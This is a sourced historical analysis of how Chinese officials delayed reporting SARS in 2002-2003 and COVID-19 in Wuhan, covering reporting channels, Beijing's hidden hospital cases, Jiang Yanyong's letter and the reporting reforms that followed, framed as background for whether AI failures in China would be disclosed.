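# Delayed disclosure of SARS in 2003 and COVID-19 in Wuhan, and what it suggests about Chinese reporting of AI failures

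## Who reports what to whom in China, and when do political meetings fall?

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a viral pneumonia that emerged in southern China's Guangdong province in November 2002. It infected more than 5,300 people in China and killed 349, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), the record of an American workshop. COVID-19, caused by a related coronavirus, appeared in December 2019 in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province in central China, and grew into a pandemic. In both outbreaks, Chinese officials held back what they knew while political meetings were under way or in preparation. The two episodes bear on whether Beijing, the Chinese public or other governments would find out if an AI system in China caused serious harm that its developer did not intend, or if a test showed that it could.

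### Three channels

A "cover-up" can mean several different failures, because news of a danger travels through separate channels. Upward reporting goes from the people who first notice a problem to higher levels of government. Public disclosure goes from officials or the media to the population. International notification goes from the national government to other governments or bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO). Different people control each channel, and one can work while another is blocked.

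China's Ministry of Health had known of the Guangdong outbreak since January 2003, and it informed the WHO around 7 February. Guangdong's health officials did not hold a press conference until 11 February. In between, residents of Guangzhou, the provincial capital, were texting one another about a "deadly flu".

The law at the time allowed a province to report an outbreak to Beijing while telling its own residents nothing. Under the rules on state secrets, an outbreak of infectious disease was a secret until the health ministry, or a body it had authorised, announced it. A doctor or journalist who spoke sooner risked punishment for leaking. The infectious diseases law of 1989 required provincial governments to publicise epidemics promptly and accurately, but only after the ministry had given permission.

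It is less clear who had the authority to inform the public in 2020. Wuhan's mayor told state television that Beijing was partly responsible for the delay, because the city needed permission to release information. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China's Response to the Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020) finds this credible, because the central government had a veto over announcements of epidemic disease. *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses* (Lv, Luo and Duckett, 2021) cites a different law, under which the local government decides when to issue public warnings in all but the gravest emergencies. Because both rules were in force, each level of government could blame the other for the delay.

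Chinese news organisations and government bodies also report to leaders through *neican*, restricted bulletins that can include what newspapers may not print. Soon after SARS, the Los Angeles Times' *Rosy Reports From Underlings Leave Chinese Leaders in the Dark* described a clinic in Hunan province that had inoculated 9,000 villagers with expired medicine. The *neican* account, unlike the news reports, covered the clinic's bloated staff, its cost overruns and its preference for profit over health. A lack of press coverage is therefore weak evidence that Beijing does not know about a problem.

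International notification comes last because the national health authorities, who deal with the WHO, can pass on only what provinces and cities have told them, and may pass on less. In 2003 the ministry invited WHO experts to China, but they then waited eight days for access to Guangdong.

### From the hospital to Beijing

China has five levels of government: the centre, provinces, cities, counties or urban districts, and townships. Each level has both a government and a Communist Party committee, and the committee leads. The most powerful person in a city is therefore its Party secretary, followed by the mayor.

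Health administration is organised by the same levels of government. Governments from the district upward have a health commission, the department that runs health policy. The national one was the Ministry of Health in 2003 and is now the National Health Commission. The centres for disease control (CDCs) are technical bodies that work alongside the commissions. There is a national centre, the China CDC, and provinces, cities and districts have their own.

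In January 2020, a doctor who saw a case of a dangerous infection was supposed to tell the hospital's public health department, because doctors could not themselves use the direct reporting system, the online network that China built after SARS. The department would then enter the case, and the network would alert the CDC in the hospital's district. The record would also go into a national database that health authorities at every level, including Beijing, could consult immediately. Before 2004, reports had moved up one level at a time, once a month.

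The network removed the intermediate steps, but someone at the local level still had to enter each case. The China CDC, which runs the system, had no power to make anyone do so. Lv and colleagues stress that its role is advisory and that it has no administrative authority over hospitals or even local CDCs.

Local leaders hold that authority. The director of a city CDC has two sets of superiors. Professional superiors in the province and in Beijing issue non-binding technical standards and guidance. The city's own leaders give binding orders, and the director's career depends on carrying them out. The Institute of Medicine volume notes that territorial governments also set the size, staffing and budget of the health bureaus beneath them, and that a ministry document takes effect only if the territorial government acquiesces. When a mayor and a ministry want different things, local health officials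 usually follow the mayor.

One reason for this arrangement is that containing an epidemic requires authority over police, transport, schools and markets, which a health ministry lacks. Another is that China's leaders credit local autonomy with much of the country's economic growth since the 1980s and have been reluctant to run everything from the capital. But the arrangement also means that the officials best placed to raise an alarm work for the people whom the alarm may embarrass.

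### Fragmented authoritarianism

The political scientists Lieberthal and Lampton (1992), in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*, call the wider pattern fragmented authoritarianism. The state is authoritarian, but below its very top, power is split among ministries and territorial governments that cannot command one another. Kenneth Lieberthal, who wrote the book's introduction, traces the split to China's system of bureaucratic ranks. A project often needs the consent of several bodies with no authority over one another, so they bargain, and each has something close to a veto. The reforms of the 1980s deepened the split by giving localities their own money and making it less dangerous to argue.

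In 2003, the army ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals. The army has its own chain of command to the Party leadership, and its governing commission has the same rank as the State Council, China's cabinet. The Ministry of Health was weak even among civilian bodies, and its minister had no seat in the Politburo, the small group of the Party's senior leaders. Military hospitals admitted many SARS patients and withheld the numbers from the ministry until mid-April, so the ministry had no way to complete the national count it was responsible for.

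Lieberthal himself acknowledged the model's limits. Its evidence came overwhelmingly from economic agencies, where foreign scholars could get interviews. As far as he knew, no scholar had had enough access to the civilian security organs or to territorial Party secretaries to offer much insight into either. This is a serious gap here because the orders of a city's or province's Party secretary count most when an outbreak begins. Lieberthal also thought that top leaders could override the bargaining below them once they intervened. This power is why Chinese responses to a crisis can turn from paralysis to mass mobilisation within days.

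Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, dates the model to 1988 and still considered it the most durable framework for studying Chinese politics, but added that journalists and non-governmental organisations had found ways into the bargaining. Xi Jinping has moved a good deal of power back to the centre since becoming Party leader in 2012. Yet Lv and colleagues found the same division in January 2020, when authorities in Wuhan ignored advice from the National Health Commission.

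### Why good news travels upward

Fragmentation explains why information gets stuck. To explain why officials change it on the way, one has to look at how they win promotion.

Chinese officials depend on the level above them for their posts. Superiors assess local leaders every year against a list of weighted tasks. Economic growth and social stability matter most, and handling a health emergency well counts for much less. Growth is easy to measure. Stability is closer to a minimum requirement, because street protests can end a leader's career, especially during an important political event.

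Stability maintenance, the official name for the second task, means preventing unrest, public alarm and open criticism. An epidemic can cause all three, and so can announcing one, so an official who suppresses the news can believe that he is doing his job. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada adds that the top posts in Wuhan and Hubei have often led to higher office, which gave their holders in 2020 more to lose from being linked to failure.

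Officials who fear that a mishap will cost them a promotion make it sound less serious when they report to their superiors, who have little reason to correct the account because they have superiors of their own. One Party member who used to draft such reports told the Los Angeles Times that there was generally "a 90% gap" between them and reality. That is one person's impression, but official figures also suggest that misreporting was a problem. The head of the national statistics bureau said that inspectors had uncovered 18,300 unlawful acts in statistics in 2002.

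These problems occur outside China too. The Institute of Medicine volume acknowledges that officials anywhere would hesitate between protecting public health and protecting the economy, and that subordinates everywhere slant their reports. But China lacks an outside check. A false report is more likely to be exposed where voters, interest groups and an opposition can examine what an agency does. In China the main check comes from above, and leaders know it works poorly. Wen Jiabao, premier from March 2003, often sent his motorcade down side roads without warning so that he could question farmers and workers himself.

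Officials also take a risk when they conceal bad news. The infectious diseases law penalises those who hide or delay reports, and after SARS the leadership was asking for more accurate information. A scholar of Party history told the Los Angeles Times that local officials no longer knew whether to lie or tell the truth, and had to work out which was riskier. The penalty for reporting bad news is immediate, but officials are penalised for hiding it only if the problem grows too large to conceal, and many problems stay small enough to hide.

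### The political calendar

Bad news is more awkward than usual at certain times of year, most regularly during the two sessions (*lianghui*), the paired yearly meetings of a people's congress and an advisory body. At the national level, these are the National People's Congress (NPC), which is the country's legislature, and the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference. The latter is not technically part of the government, as the University of Glasgow's *What Can China's "Two Sessions" Tell Us about Its Covid-19 "Normalization" Policy?* explains. Cities and provinces hold their own two sessions, mostly in January, and the national meetings follow in early March.

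The main event at each level is the government work report, in which the mayor, governor or premier recounts the past year's achievements and sets goals for the next. Local leaders present their record each year to an audience that includes their superiors. China Daily's *Chinese provinces begin two sessions meetings* (2021) reports that the governor of Henan announced growth of 1.3 percent and a 3 percent rise in personal income. Congresses also pass laws and fill offices.

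The Party Congress, a more important meeting, is held every five years to renew the Communist Party's leadership. The NPC session the following March appoints the corresponding government leaders. The congress of November 2002 began the handover from Jiang Zemin to Hu Jintao, and the NPC completed it in March 2003. The first known SARS cases also appeared in November 2002, so the disease was spreading throughout the four-month handover.

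Officials and editors know they are expected to present good news around political meetings. Philip J. Cunningham, a journalist who covered China at the time, recalled in Nieman Reports' *Medical Reporting* that before the 2002 congress the authorities swept the streets, padlocked brothels, rounded up petty criminals and painted the grass green. State media went into "good-news gear", leaving little room for a gloomy story from the south. After the congress, controls loosened and reporters could investigate again, within limits. Cunningham thought the silence about the new disease in those first weeks might have been coincidental rather than deliberate. The local two sessions are as carefully staged. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada describes officials censoring anything that might make the government look less than competent and benevolent.

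Testing whether a political meeting delayed disclosure requires exact dates, because a motive to hide bad news during a meeting does not show that the meeting caused a delay. The most detailed source for January 2020 is *武汉新冠之疫史事日志（初稿）*, a day-by-day chronicle by an anonymous Wuhan resident, 武汉劫余子 (2020), who took the city's dates from notices on the Wuhan government's website. The city and the province each held both a congress and a meeting of the advisory body, one pair straight after the other, and the provincial pair also met in Wuhan. Some accounts wrongly assign the congress only to the city and the advisory body only to the province.

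Political meetings can be postponed once Beijing has acknowledged an emergency. According to *China's Provincial "Two Sessions" and Covid-19* (Li, Wang and Snape, 2020), most provinces had finished their sessions by then, but Sichuan and Yunnan postponed theirs. CGTN reported Sichuan's announcement on 28 January in *Provincial 'Two Sessions' in SW China's Sichuan delayed* (2020). The national sessions were postponed from March to late May, according to *学习参考资料* (2020), a study guide from Tsinghua University's Party propaganda department.

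| Meeting | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Party Congress, Beijing | November 2002 | Institute of Medicine |
| National two sessions, Beijing | March 2003 | Nieman Reports |
| Wuhan advisory body | 6–10 January 2020 | 武汉劫余子 |
| Wuhan people's congress | 7–10 January 2020 | 武汉劫余子 |
| Hubei two sessions, held in Wuhan | 11–17 January 2020 (advisory body opened on the 11th, congress on the 12th) | Lv and colleagues; 武汉劫余子 |
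| National two sessions, Beijing | Normally early March; held 21–28 May 2020 | CGTN; Tsinghua University |

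## How was SARS kept quiet in 2002 and 2003?

Between the Party Congress in November 2002 and the close of the National People's Congress in March 2003, SARS spread from a few cities in Guangdong to Beijing, Hong Kong, Hanoi and Toronto. Chinese officials did not keep it completely secret throughout this period. The most serious concealment came later, in Beijing, when the official count left out dozens of patients in the city's hospitals.

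### The first cases and the unopened report

The earliest known patient fell ill on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, a city near Guangzhou. He was a village leader who had recently prepared chicken, cat and snake as food. Nobody realised at the time that he had a new disease. *Epidemiologic Clues to SARS Origin in China* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2004) reports that investigators found him only later, by searching old cases. An early cluster in the city of Heyuan did attract attention. A restaurant chef there, who had fallen ill in December, infected six health workers and the physician who rode with him in the ambulance to Guangzhou.

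News of the cluster moved up the hierarchy within weeks. A doctor in Guangzhou who was treating a patient from Heyuan alerted the local anti-epidemic station, and on 2 January a team of experts went to Heyuan and diagnosed a viral infection. The Ministry of Health sent its own team, which arrived in Guangzhou on 20 January. But local newspapers that had reported a rush on pharmacies in early January later printed headlines calling the unknown virus a rumour and quoted official assurances that there was no epidemic, according to the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak*.

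According to Cao Liping (2003), in *从“非典”谈突发公共卫生事件信息公开*, some experts had recognised how contagious the disease was by 21 January and proposed that day that the public be told. The province announced the outbreak three weeks later. Cao worked at the ministry's own health inspection centre and had little reason to exaggerate the delay.

Meanwhile, experts from the ministry and the province had investigated another cluster, in the city of Zhongshan. They sent their report to the provincial health bureau on 27 January. It was marked "top secret", so only the most senior provincial health officials could open it, and none of them was available for three days. After one of them read it, the bureau sent a bulletin to hospitals across the province. By then most health workers were on holiday for the Chinese New Year, and few saw the warning.

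The three days came at a bad time, because new cases were rising sharply in late January and peaked at about 55 a day at the end of the first week of February, according to figures from Xu and colleagues. Among the patients they could classify, 19 had fallen ill in December, 173 in January and 718 in February. Nearly a third of the January patients were health workers, the bulletin's intended readers.

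Reading the report sooner might not have helped much, however. The Institute of Medicine volume, the source for the story of the unopened report, says the document did not mention that the disease seemed highly contagious or call for strict precautions. If Cao is right about what the experts knew on 21 January, the report that reached the bureau six days later left out their most urgent finding.

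Reporting within the province then improved. From 3 February, every hospital in Guangdong had to report suspected cases to its local CDC by telephone immediately, and the local CDC forwarded them to the provincial centre the same day. Guidelines on hospital infection control followed on 9 February. Guangdong's health officials were therefore counting patients systematically more than a week before they told the public about any cases.

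### The outbreak as a state secret

The "top secret" mark followed from the rule that kept unannounced outbreaks secret. Human Rights in China's *State Secrets* explains that top secret was the highest of China's three grades of secret. The general secrecy law defined state secrets as matters with "a vital bearing on state security and national interests", and officials could also classify information after it had become public. *SARS, Avian Flu, and Other Challenges*, which the Congressional Research Service wrote for the US Congress in 2004, attributes the specific rule on infectious diseases to a 1996 law whose text did not appear to be available.

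The rule most damaged communication between places at the same level. Guangdong's health authorities could not discuss the report with their counterparts in other provinces, or with neighbouring Hong Kong, which has its own government and health service. When Hong Kong officials tried to confirm what they had heard, a Guangdong health official told them that the law required infectious diseases to be classed as state secrets. This left hospitals elsewhere in China unprepared. The doctors in Beijing who treated northern China's first patient, admitted on 2 March, had little information about the disease. Inner Mongolia's first patient sought treatment around 20 March, but doctors there did not make the correct diagnosis until early April.

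The infectious diseases law listed the diseases that local officials had to report, and atypical pneumonia, as doctors were then calling SARS, was not on the list. The government could add diseases, but the law set out no procedure for doing so. Officials therefore had no legal duty to report the outbreak in January, and they risked a charge of leaking secrets if they spoke about it. The ministry did not add SARS to the list until mid-April.

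### Text messages and the announcement of 11 February

The news blackout first failed when text messages about a "deadly flu" spread around Guangzhou. By the evening of 8 February, local websites were also mentioning bird flu and anthrax. On 10 February, a notice in the local media acknowledged the disease and recommended fresh air, hand washing and vinegar fumes. Residents emptied pharmacies of antibiotics and flu medicine, and some cities ran out of vinegar.

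The Guangzhou city government and the provincial health department each held a press conference the next day. The province reported 305 cases, and its officials admitted that they had no effective drug and had only tentatively contained the outbreak. The total given to the WHO included five deaths. The rumours explain the city's press conference better than its new rules on open government, to which Cao attributes the city's prompt action. The rules made disclosure the norm and secrecy the exception. They took effect on 1 January and produced no announcement for almost six weeks, whereas the press conferences came within days of the text messages. The rules may still have made it easier for city officials to justify speaking.

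The announcement was also too reassuring. The city government described the illness as "comprehensively" under effective control, and the next day the state news agency, Xinhua, reported no new cases. The optimism had some basis, because new cases in Guangdong had just peaked and were falling sharply, but 319 more people in the province fell ill in March.

It is uncertain whether the WHO learned of the outbreak before the public did. The Institute of Medicine volume gives the earlier date, around 7 February. The chronology in WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003) begins its account of official contact on 11 February, the day of the press conferences, with the report of 305 cases. The WHO is the more reliable source on what it received. Before that report, a computer system that searches the world's news for signs of disease had picked up hints of the November outbreak. Three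 days after the report, WHO's *Acute respiratory syndrome* (2003) gave the ministry's account that the illness was consistent with atypical pneumonia and the outbreak was coming under control.

On 21 February, a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong and was already ill checked into the ninth floor of a Hong Kong hotel, where he infected at least 12 other guests and visitors. Some carried the virus into hospitals in Hong Kong, Vietnam and Singapore, and others flew home with it to Toronto and elsewhere. The outbreak was public knowledge by then, so secrecy about its existence cannot explain how the disease left China. But according to the WHO, hospital staff in those places did not know that a new disease had appeared and treated their first patients without protective equipment. Until then, the WHO had had little to pass on except totals and an assurance that the outbreak was coming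 under control.

### The silence of March

Guangdong's newspapers had about 12 days of relative freedom before the provincial propaganda bureau stopped the coverage again on 23 February, after some of them began to question how the government had handled the outbreak. The blackout lasted through the NPC session in March, though the timing does not establish whether the session was the reason for it. The Los Angeles Times' *Fearing Panic, China Remains Quiet About Mystery Illness* reported that month that officials had told the media not to cover the story during the congress. Nieman Reports says that local journalists who tried to pursue the story later described a memo ordering them to stop.

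The government kept some contact with the WHO. On 10 March, while the congress was in session, the Ministry of Health asked the WHO for technical and laboratory help in finding the cause of the Guangdong outbreak, even though Chinese newspapers could not mention the disease. Two days later the WHO issued a global alert about severe pneumonia among hospital staff in Asia, and on 15 March it issued an emergency travel advisory, which the Chinese media were not allowed to report. Many people still read the warning by email or text message, but staff who answered the phone at two major Beijing hospitals told the Los Angeles Times that they had not heard of it.

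Immediately after the congress closed on 18 March, the foreign ministry issued a short statement that the outbreak in the south was under control. Two days later, the WHO's representative in China, Henk Bekedam, had heard reports of cases and perhaps deaths in Beijing. Health officials there told reporters they had no information.

Even the help the ministry had requested was slow to work, because the WHO lacked the samples and data it needed. According to the Congressional Research Service, China was still withholding biological samples, test results and details of treatment in mid-March. Around 20 March, Walgate's *Guangdong doctor linked to SARS outbreak* reported that China had only recently agreed to share data and samples. WHO experts reached Guangdong on 2 April, and the authorities did not let them inspect Beijing's military hospitals until 9 April.

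The government first admitted that SARS had spread beyond Guangdong at least a week after the congress ended, though sources disagree about the date. The Institute of Medicine volume gives 25 March, but Nieman Reports quotes the Ministry of Health as announcing that day that it had recently found no cases in Beijing or anywhere else in China. The Congressional Research Service gives 27 March, when officials reported more than 800 cases in Guangdong and 34 deaths, three of them in Beijing.

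### Beijing's military hospitals

Much of what outsiders know about Beijing in early March comes from Jiang Yanyong, a semi-retired 71-year-old surgeon at Hospital 301, a leading army hospital in the capital. His account appeared in translation in Time's *Beijing's SARS Attack* (2003). Around the time the two sessions opened, Hospital 301 admitted an elderly man, suspected he had SARS, and transferred him to Hospital 302, an army hospital for infectious diseases. The doctors there had no experience of SARS, and ten doctors and nurses caught it from him. He died two days after he arrived, and his wife died soon afterwards. Health ministry officials then called hospital leaders to a meeting, told them the disease had reached Beijing, and forbade them to publicise what they knew, in order to "ensure stability" during the sessions.

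Jiang wrote that he had learned this from colleagues. Feng (2023), in *Doctor who exposed the size of the 2003 SARS outbreak dies*, writes that Jiang attended a briefing himself, but his letter does not support this. Another physician in the Beijing area confirmed to *Time* that officials had briefed medical staff and told them to keep quiet.

If Jiang's account is accurate, it complicates the usual division of blame. According to the Institute of Medicine volume, the ministry could not get figures from the army, and city authorities hid the scale of the outbreak from the Party leadership and the public. The army's independence had a legal basis, since the 1991 implementing rules of the infectious diseases law made the army's own health authority, not the ministry, responsible for supervising disease control in the military. But Jiang said that ministry officials knew in March that Beijing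 had cases and ordered the silence themselves. Both accounts can be true, since the ministry could have known that SARS was in the capital without knowing how many patients the military hospitals had. In that case, though, its denials later in March were knowingly false.

The size of the Beijing outbreak when the NPC opened is hard to establish. The Institute of Medicine volume describes the epidemic as "raging" in the city by 1 March, but also dates the first admission in northern China to 2 March. The second statement is more specific and fits Jiang's account better. The outbreak was therefore probably a small cluster when the congress began, and it grew while hospital staff had to keep quiet about it.

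China's top leaders first gave explicit direction on SARS on 2 April, when Wen Jiabao chaired a meeting of the State Council. Relying on a Ministry of Health briefing, the council declared that the disease had "already been brought under effective control". That day, the WHO advised people not to travel to Hong Kong or Guangdong, the first such advice in its history. On 3 April, the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told the press that Beijing had had 12 cases and three deaths. The same day, four and a half months after the first case, the China CDC sent hospitals its first nationwide bulletin on preventing the disease. On 4 April, its director made an unprecedented apology for poor coordination of information. Two days later, Wen was still inviting foreigners to visit China.

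### Jiang Yanyong's letter

After seeing Zhang's statement on television, Jiang telephoned colleagues at another army hospital, No. 309, who told him that their hospital alone had admitted 60 SARS patients, of whom seven had died. He described what he had learned in a letter, with his name and two home telephone numbers at the top. On 4 April he sent it to the state broadcaster, CCTV, and to Phoenix, a Hong Kong television station, but neither used it.

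A copy of the letter reached Susan Jakes, then a correspondent for Time in Beijing, on 8 April. In Michigan Public's *My meeting with Jiang Yanyong* (2023), she recalls that another source let her listen to a call with a relative at a Beijing military hospital, whose account matched the letter in almost every detail. She met Jiang at a hotel that afternoon and offered to leave out his name. He refused because he thought people would be more likely to believe a named doctor. Time published the story that night.

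By the next day Jiang had a higher figure. PBS NewsHour's *China Accused of Concealing Extent of SARS Spread* (2003) reported his new total of 106 cases in Beijing, more than five times the official number. The gap between the official count and other estimates stayed wide until 20 April:

| Date in 2003 | Official figures for Beijing | Other figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 12 cases, 3 deaths | | Time |
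| 8 April | 19 cases, 4 deaths | 60 cases and 7 deaths at Hospital 309 alone (Jiang) | Time |
| 9 April | 19 cases, 4 deaths | 106 cases (Jiang) | PBS NewsHour |
| 16 April | 37 cases | Probably 100 to 200 cases (a WHO expert) | Congressional Research Service |
| 20 April | 339 cases, 18 deaths, and 402 suspected cases | | Los Angeles Times |

Jiang had not exaggerated. The government's figure on 20 April was more than three times his highest estimate, although some of those patients must have fallen ill in the 11 days between the two.

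The concealment continued for a time after the letter. By the end of the next day, the army had ordered Jiang to stop talking to foreigners. When WHO inspectors toured Beijing's hospitals the following week, staff hid patients from them. Jakes, relying partly on Jiang, describes one hospital that moved its patients to a hotel and another that drove them around the city in ambulances until the inspectors had left. Chinese doctors told the Washington Post that their hospitals had moved more than 70 patients in this way on the city government's orders. Deceiving the inspectors took planning and the cooperation of many people, so it cannot be put down to poor communication between agencies.

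On 16 April, WHO investigators said publicly that the international community did not trust Beijing's figures. They objected that the count left out both suspected cases and patients in military hospitals. The WHO could not inspect hospitals without permission or compel the government to release its numbers, but it could withhold its endorsement, which mattered because foreigners were deciding whether to travel to China.

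### The reversal of 17–20 April

The leadership's public tone had begun to change on 13 April, when Wen called the overall situation "grave". On 17 April the Politburo's Standing Committee, the small group that leads the Party, warned officials against covering up cases and demanded accurate and prompt reports. Every province now had to report each day's cases by noon the next day, and the state media began to publish the figures. A joint team that included leading members of the ministry and the military took charge in Beijing, and this dealt with the split between civilian and army hospitals. The Party's instruction mobilised lower levels of government within days, whereas the State Council's meeting on 2 April had drawn little response from them.

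The new count had already been under way since 15 April, when an inspection team of several hundred people led by Gao Qiang, a deputy health minister, began visiting Beijing's hospitals and registering patients. The leadership was therefore checking the capital's figures a week after Time published Jiang's letter and a day before the WHO made its doubts public. Pressure had been building from several directions, including foreign travel warnings and the text messages Chinese people were sending one another, so it is impossible to say how much the letter achieved alone. It was, however, the first public accusation from a named senior insider.

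Gao announced the results on 20 April at a televised press conference. Beijing had 339 confirmed cases, nine times the 37 the government had reported a few days earlier. Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, Meng Xuenong, were due to appear but did not, and Gao denied knowing of any dismissals. Less than an hour later, Xinhua reported in three one-line items that the Party had removed both men from their Party posts and that Gao would take over Zhang's. The Los Angeles Times' *China Admits SARS Outbreak Far Worse, Fires 2 Key Officials* noted that Xinhua gave no reason. Both men also lost their government positions.

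Gao conceded that the ministry had prepared badly and given unclear instructions, but he denied any cover-up. He said that doctors had only recently confirmed many of the suspected cases, and that the city's hospitals had not shared their statistics because they answered to different authorities. Cao also blames divided management and blocked information channels. This explanation is partly right, since the hospitals were divided. But it does not account for the patients in the ambulances, and the ministry had earlier insisted that its figures were complete and included the 16 military hospitals.

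Some observers saw the dismissals as a move by the new leader, Hu Jintao, against allies of his predecessor, Jiang Zemin. Philip J. Cunningham, in Nieman Reports, counts both Zhang and Meng among Jiang's protégés. The evidence of Meng's tie to Jiang is weak, because Meng had held an important post in the Communist Youth League, which Hu once led. It is at least as likely that the leadership dismissed the two men because they were the officials most visibly responsible for Beijing's false figures, one from the ministry and one from the city.

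The State Council sent inspectors to 26 provinces to look for unreported cases. By 8 May, the authorities had dismissed or penalised more than 120 officials for responding too slowly or weakly, and by one estimate the total was nearly 1,000 by the end of the month. Local governments that had hesitated now sealed off villages and university campuses, and by 7 May Beijing had 18,000 people in quarantine. Reporting became faster but was still not entirely honest. The Institute of Medicine volume describes a pattern in which reported cases fell after superiors demanded lower numbers.

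People who had spoken too early gained little from the new policy. On 23 April, three days after the government admitted to hundreds of cases in the capital, the People's Daily reported the arrest of someone who had sent messages about an undiagnosed contagious disease in Beijing. The stated reason was that the city had never had such an illness. Two Xinhua editors lost their jobs for publishing a document about SARS, although Cunningham heard that the agency had found them other work. The police investigated 107 cases of spreading "rumours" about the disease by internet or mobile phone. The leadership wanted officials to pass accurate information upwards, but still intended to decide what the public could say.

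Jiang escaped this treatment for a time. Leading newspapers put his name on their front pages, and his picture appeared on billboards. In February 2004, he wrote to China's leaders again, this time about the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, when his operating rooms received 89 people with gunshot wounds in two hours. He asked the Party to reverse its official verdict on the protests. The authorities detained him and his wife, interrogated him daily and then kept him under surveillance of varying strictness for the rest of his life. He died on 11 March 2023, aged 91. Censors removed news of his death and even his name from the Chinese internet, according to *Chinese SARS whistleblower Jiang Yanyong dies at 91*, an obituary reposted by FIPA. He was punished more severely after the letter about 1989 than after the SARS letter, which had brought him an order to stop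 talking to foreigners and then public praise.

### What was unknown, and the final toll

Chinese officials were dealing with a disease that nobody understood. Its early symptoms resembled those of influenza, and doctors had no reliable test, vaccine or treatment. On 18 February, the China CDC's chief virologist blamed chlamydia, a bacterium, after examining only two samples. Only the China CDC could legally hold samples of the virus, which made the search harder, and researchers from other government bodies who travelled to Guangdong for samples came back with none. Foreign laboratories also followed a false lead. Walgate's *On the science of SARS* records that they isolated a different virus, human metapneumovirus, in mid-March. According to WHO's *2003 - Singapore* (2003), scientists conclusively identified the cause, a new coronavirus, on 17 April, the day of the Politburo meeting.

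This uncertainty is a fair defence of some of what happened. Gail Henderson, a professor of social medicine, argued for restraint at a Washington roundtable that May, published as the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Dangerous Secrets* (2003). She objected to the event's accusatory title and pointed out that few governments, rich or poor, had been immediately open about the spread of HIV. In January, officials in Guangdong could not have known that a local pneumonia would reach 20 or more countries, and until February it might have passed for a bad flu season.

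The defence is much weaker for March and April. Hospitals can count patients without knowing which virus they have, and other countries did not need to know the cause to act. The WHO found that after its alert of 15 March, every country with imported cases, except for the provinces of China, stopped further spread or kept it very low by isolating patients quickly and tracing their contacts.

The WHO announced on 5 July 2003 that all known chains of human-to-human transmission had been broken. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) gives a final count of 5,327 cases and 349 deaths in mainland China, and 8,096 cases and 774 deaths worldwide. Hong Kong had 1,755 cases and 299 deaths. About one in five patients, in China and worldwide, was a health worker. Guangdong, where the disease began, had recorded 1,454 cases by the end of April, so nearly three quarters of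 the mainland's cases occurred outside Guangdong or after the government had changed course.

The mainland totals are uncertain. About 7 percent of recorded patients died there, compared with 17 percent in Hong Kong. Guangdong identified cases by symptoms, X-rays and contact history without requiring a laboratory test, so its count may include people with other kinds of pneumonia, which would lower the death rate. Deaths that hospitals did not report would also lower it, and the published figures do not show how much each factor contributed.

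## What did China change after SARS?

In April 2003, China's leadership had to send inspectors into Beijing's hospitals to find out how many people had SARS. Most of the reforms that followed were meant to get such figures to the Ministry of Health without an inspection. They made reporting compulsory and much faster but changed little about who could tell the public about outbreaks.

### A duty to report

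The State Council issued the first reform, a regulation on public health emergencies, on 9 May 2003, while thousands of people in Beijing were still in quarantine. Drafting and adopting it took a record 15 days according to Beijing Review (2013), a state magazine, or 20 days according to CCTV's *Regulation on public health emergencies welcomed* (2003).

Before SARS, China had no command system for such emergencies and no clear rules on which agency should assess them and act. Zeng, an epidemiologist who led a research team to Guangdong, told Beijing Review that many hospitals had covered up confirmed cases because staff feared blame for new infections. He advised the central government that up-to-date case numbers were more urgent than telling the public what caused the disease.

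The amended text, the State Council's *Regulation on Responses to Public Health Emergencies* (2011), covers any actual or possible outbreak of an infectious disease, clusters of illness with no known cause, lost samples of dangerous microbes, and serious food or workplace poisoning. A hospital that finds any of these has two hours to tell the county health department. The department then has two hours to tell the county government, and must inform the health department above it and the national ministry at the same time. Each level of government also reports to the next, with two hours allowed from county to city, two from city to province, and one from province to ministry. If everyone takes the full time, the ministry hears from the county health department within four hours and from the province within nine. In January 2003, the report on the Zhongshan cluster sat unopened in a provincial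 office for three days.

The duty covers unexplained illness, so officials could no longer say, as they could in early 2003, that a disease was not on the legal list. To address the secrecy that had left other provinces unprepared, the regulation also requires a province with an emergency to notify its neighbours, and the ministry to notify every province and the army.

The regulation forbids anyone to conceal, delay or falsify a report, or to hint that someone else should. Heads of local governments and health departments who break this rule face demotion or removal, dismissal if the disease spreads, and prosecution if they have committed a crime. These penalties also give an official who has already delayed a report a reason not to admit it.

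Ordinary people gained a formal way to bypass local officials. Anyone may report a danger to the government, or report a local government's failures to the level above, and the regulation provides for rewards for useful reports. This right covers only reports to the authorities, so it would not have covered Jiang Yanyong's letter to two television stations.

### SARS on the legal list

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) revised the infectious diseases law on 28 August 2004. A later text of the law, the NPC's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Prevention and Treatment* (2013), sorts diseases into three classes. Class A contains only plague and cholera, Class B includes AIDS, tuberculosis and measles, and Class C includes influenza and mumps. SARS is in Class B, but the law allows Class A measures against it, including compulsory isolation with the help of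 the police.

The old law had no procedure for adding a disease. The new one let the health ministry add diseases to Class B or C by announcement. Using Class A measures, the strongest, against an unexplained disease still required a political decision, because the ministry needed the State Council's approval.

The law also covers the military hospitals that withheld their numbers in 2003. Military hospitals that treat the general public must report under the ministry's rules, and the army's health department must tell the ministry about any outbreak it finds. The army still supervises disease control in its own ranks.

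### One case, from the ward to Beijing

The direct reporting system began operating nationwide on 1 January 2004. It replaced monthly reports, which had taken 30 to 40 days to reach the ministry when counties still sent them by post, according to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*.

Under the ministry's 2006 reporting rules, *突发公共卫生事件与传染病疫情监测信息报告管理办法*, a doctor who suspected that a patient had SARS had to fill in a report card immediately. The hospital's disease-reporting staff then checked the card and had two hours to enter it online. A clinic without an internet connection telephoned or faxed the county CDC, which then had two hours to enter the case. The two-hour limit also applied to plague, cholera, pulmonary anthrax, polio and human cases of highly pathogenic bird flu. For other listed diseases, the limit was 24 hours. Earlier limits for diseases such as typhoid and malaria had been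 shorter, at six hours in cities and 12 in rural areas (China Daily, 2003).

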